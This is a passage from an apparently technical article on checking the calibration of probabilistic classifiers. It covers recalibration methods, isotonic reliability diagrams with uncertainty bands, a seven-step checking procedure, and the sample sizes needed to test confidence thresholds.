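They also used log loss to compare five recalibration methods. Beta calibration lowered it by 13.7% on average, and Venn–Abers predictors, which build on isotonic regression, by 14.2%. Platt scaling helped in only about half of the tests. For strong models such as CatBoost, recalibration often made the log loss worse, perhaps partly because setting aside cases for recalibration left less training data. An analyst can therefore often choose between methods without using bins, but still needs a calibration error to check whether the chosen model's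 probabilities match observed frequencies.

### Isotonic reliability diagrams

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) draws reliability diagrams with isotonic regression, which also avoids hand-picked bins. The procedure starts with one bin for each distinct score. It merges two adjacent bins whenever the one with higher scores has the lower observed frequency, and stops when no such pair remains. Tied scores start in the same bin, so row order has no effect.

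For the ten rain forecasts from the first section, the result is four bins:

| Scores | Observed frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | 1 |

The diagram plots these frequencies against the original scores. Replacing the scores with these frequencies lowers the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.167. Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration by this reduction, which is 0.074 here. In a small sample, this measure is too high on average because the curve also fits the noise.

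A band around the diagonal shows how much noise to expect. To compute it, an analyst draws a new outcome for every case, using the case's score as the probability, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the band covers the middle 95% of the refitted curves at each score. A curve outside the band is evidence of miscalibration at that score.

In the 10,000-case example, the frequency falls from 0.69 at a score of 0.65 to 0.59 at 0.95. Isotonic regression assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, so it merges the two groups and the curve is flat at 0.68. Ten equal-count bins also merged the groups and showed no error, but the isotonic diagram does show one. At 0.95 the band would run from about 0.90 to 0.99, and the curve would be far below it. Merging the groups makes the gap at 0.95 look smaller than it is, 0.27 instead of 0.36.

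### A checking procedure

An analyst who has a model's scores and outcomes can check its calibration in seven steps.

1. Test the program. Give it random confidences, for which the formula above supplies the right answer. Shuffle the rows and see whether the result changes. Make sure that the error is never smaller than the difference between mean score and event rate.
2. Count the distinct scores. If there are only a few, group the cases by value. Otherwise calculate the error with both equal-width and equal-count bins, using perhaps 10, 20 and 50 of each, and report all six results.
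3. Put the sampling floor beside each result. The simplest way is to draw outcomes from the scores, as for the band in the diagram, and average the error over 1,000 such draws with the same bins.
4. Give an interval for the error, preferably based on a debiased estimate.
5. Add one measure without bins, such as the range of cumulative differences divided by σ. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics* includes this measure along with binned errors and errors for subgroups.
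6. Draw a reliability diagram with an uncertainty band and the number of cases at each score.
7. Test the score ranges and groups on which decisions depend, chosen before looking at the outcomes.

The interval in step 4 can be centred too high. Nguyen and O'Connor redraw each bin's frequency at random around the observed one, recalculate the error each time, and report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. But the observed frequencies already contain noise, and redrawing them adds the same amount again. With 1,000 evenly spread scores and ten bins, a calibrated model has a sampling floor of 0.041, but this interval would be centred on about 0.058. Ordinary resampling of the cases has the same problem. In segmentation, it is also important to resample whole images, since neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

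Uncertainty bars on calibration diagrams can be too short. Han and colleagues use 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy in a bin of n answers. If all 30 answers in a bin are right, this formula gives a bar of zero length, although an exact 95% interval would extend down to 88%.

Step 7 is the most useful for someone who acts on the scores, but it can require a lot of data. Suppose a company plans to skip human review whenever a model's confidence is 95%, and wants to know if those answers are right only 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, it needs about 185 answers with that confidence. If only 1% of answers qualify, a random test set would have to contain about 18,500. If the company plans five such tests, one for each of five kinds of question, and adjusts the significance threshold to account for this, it needs about 265 such answers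 for each kind.
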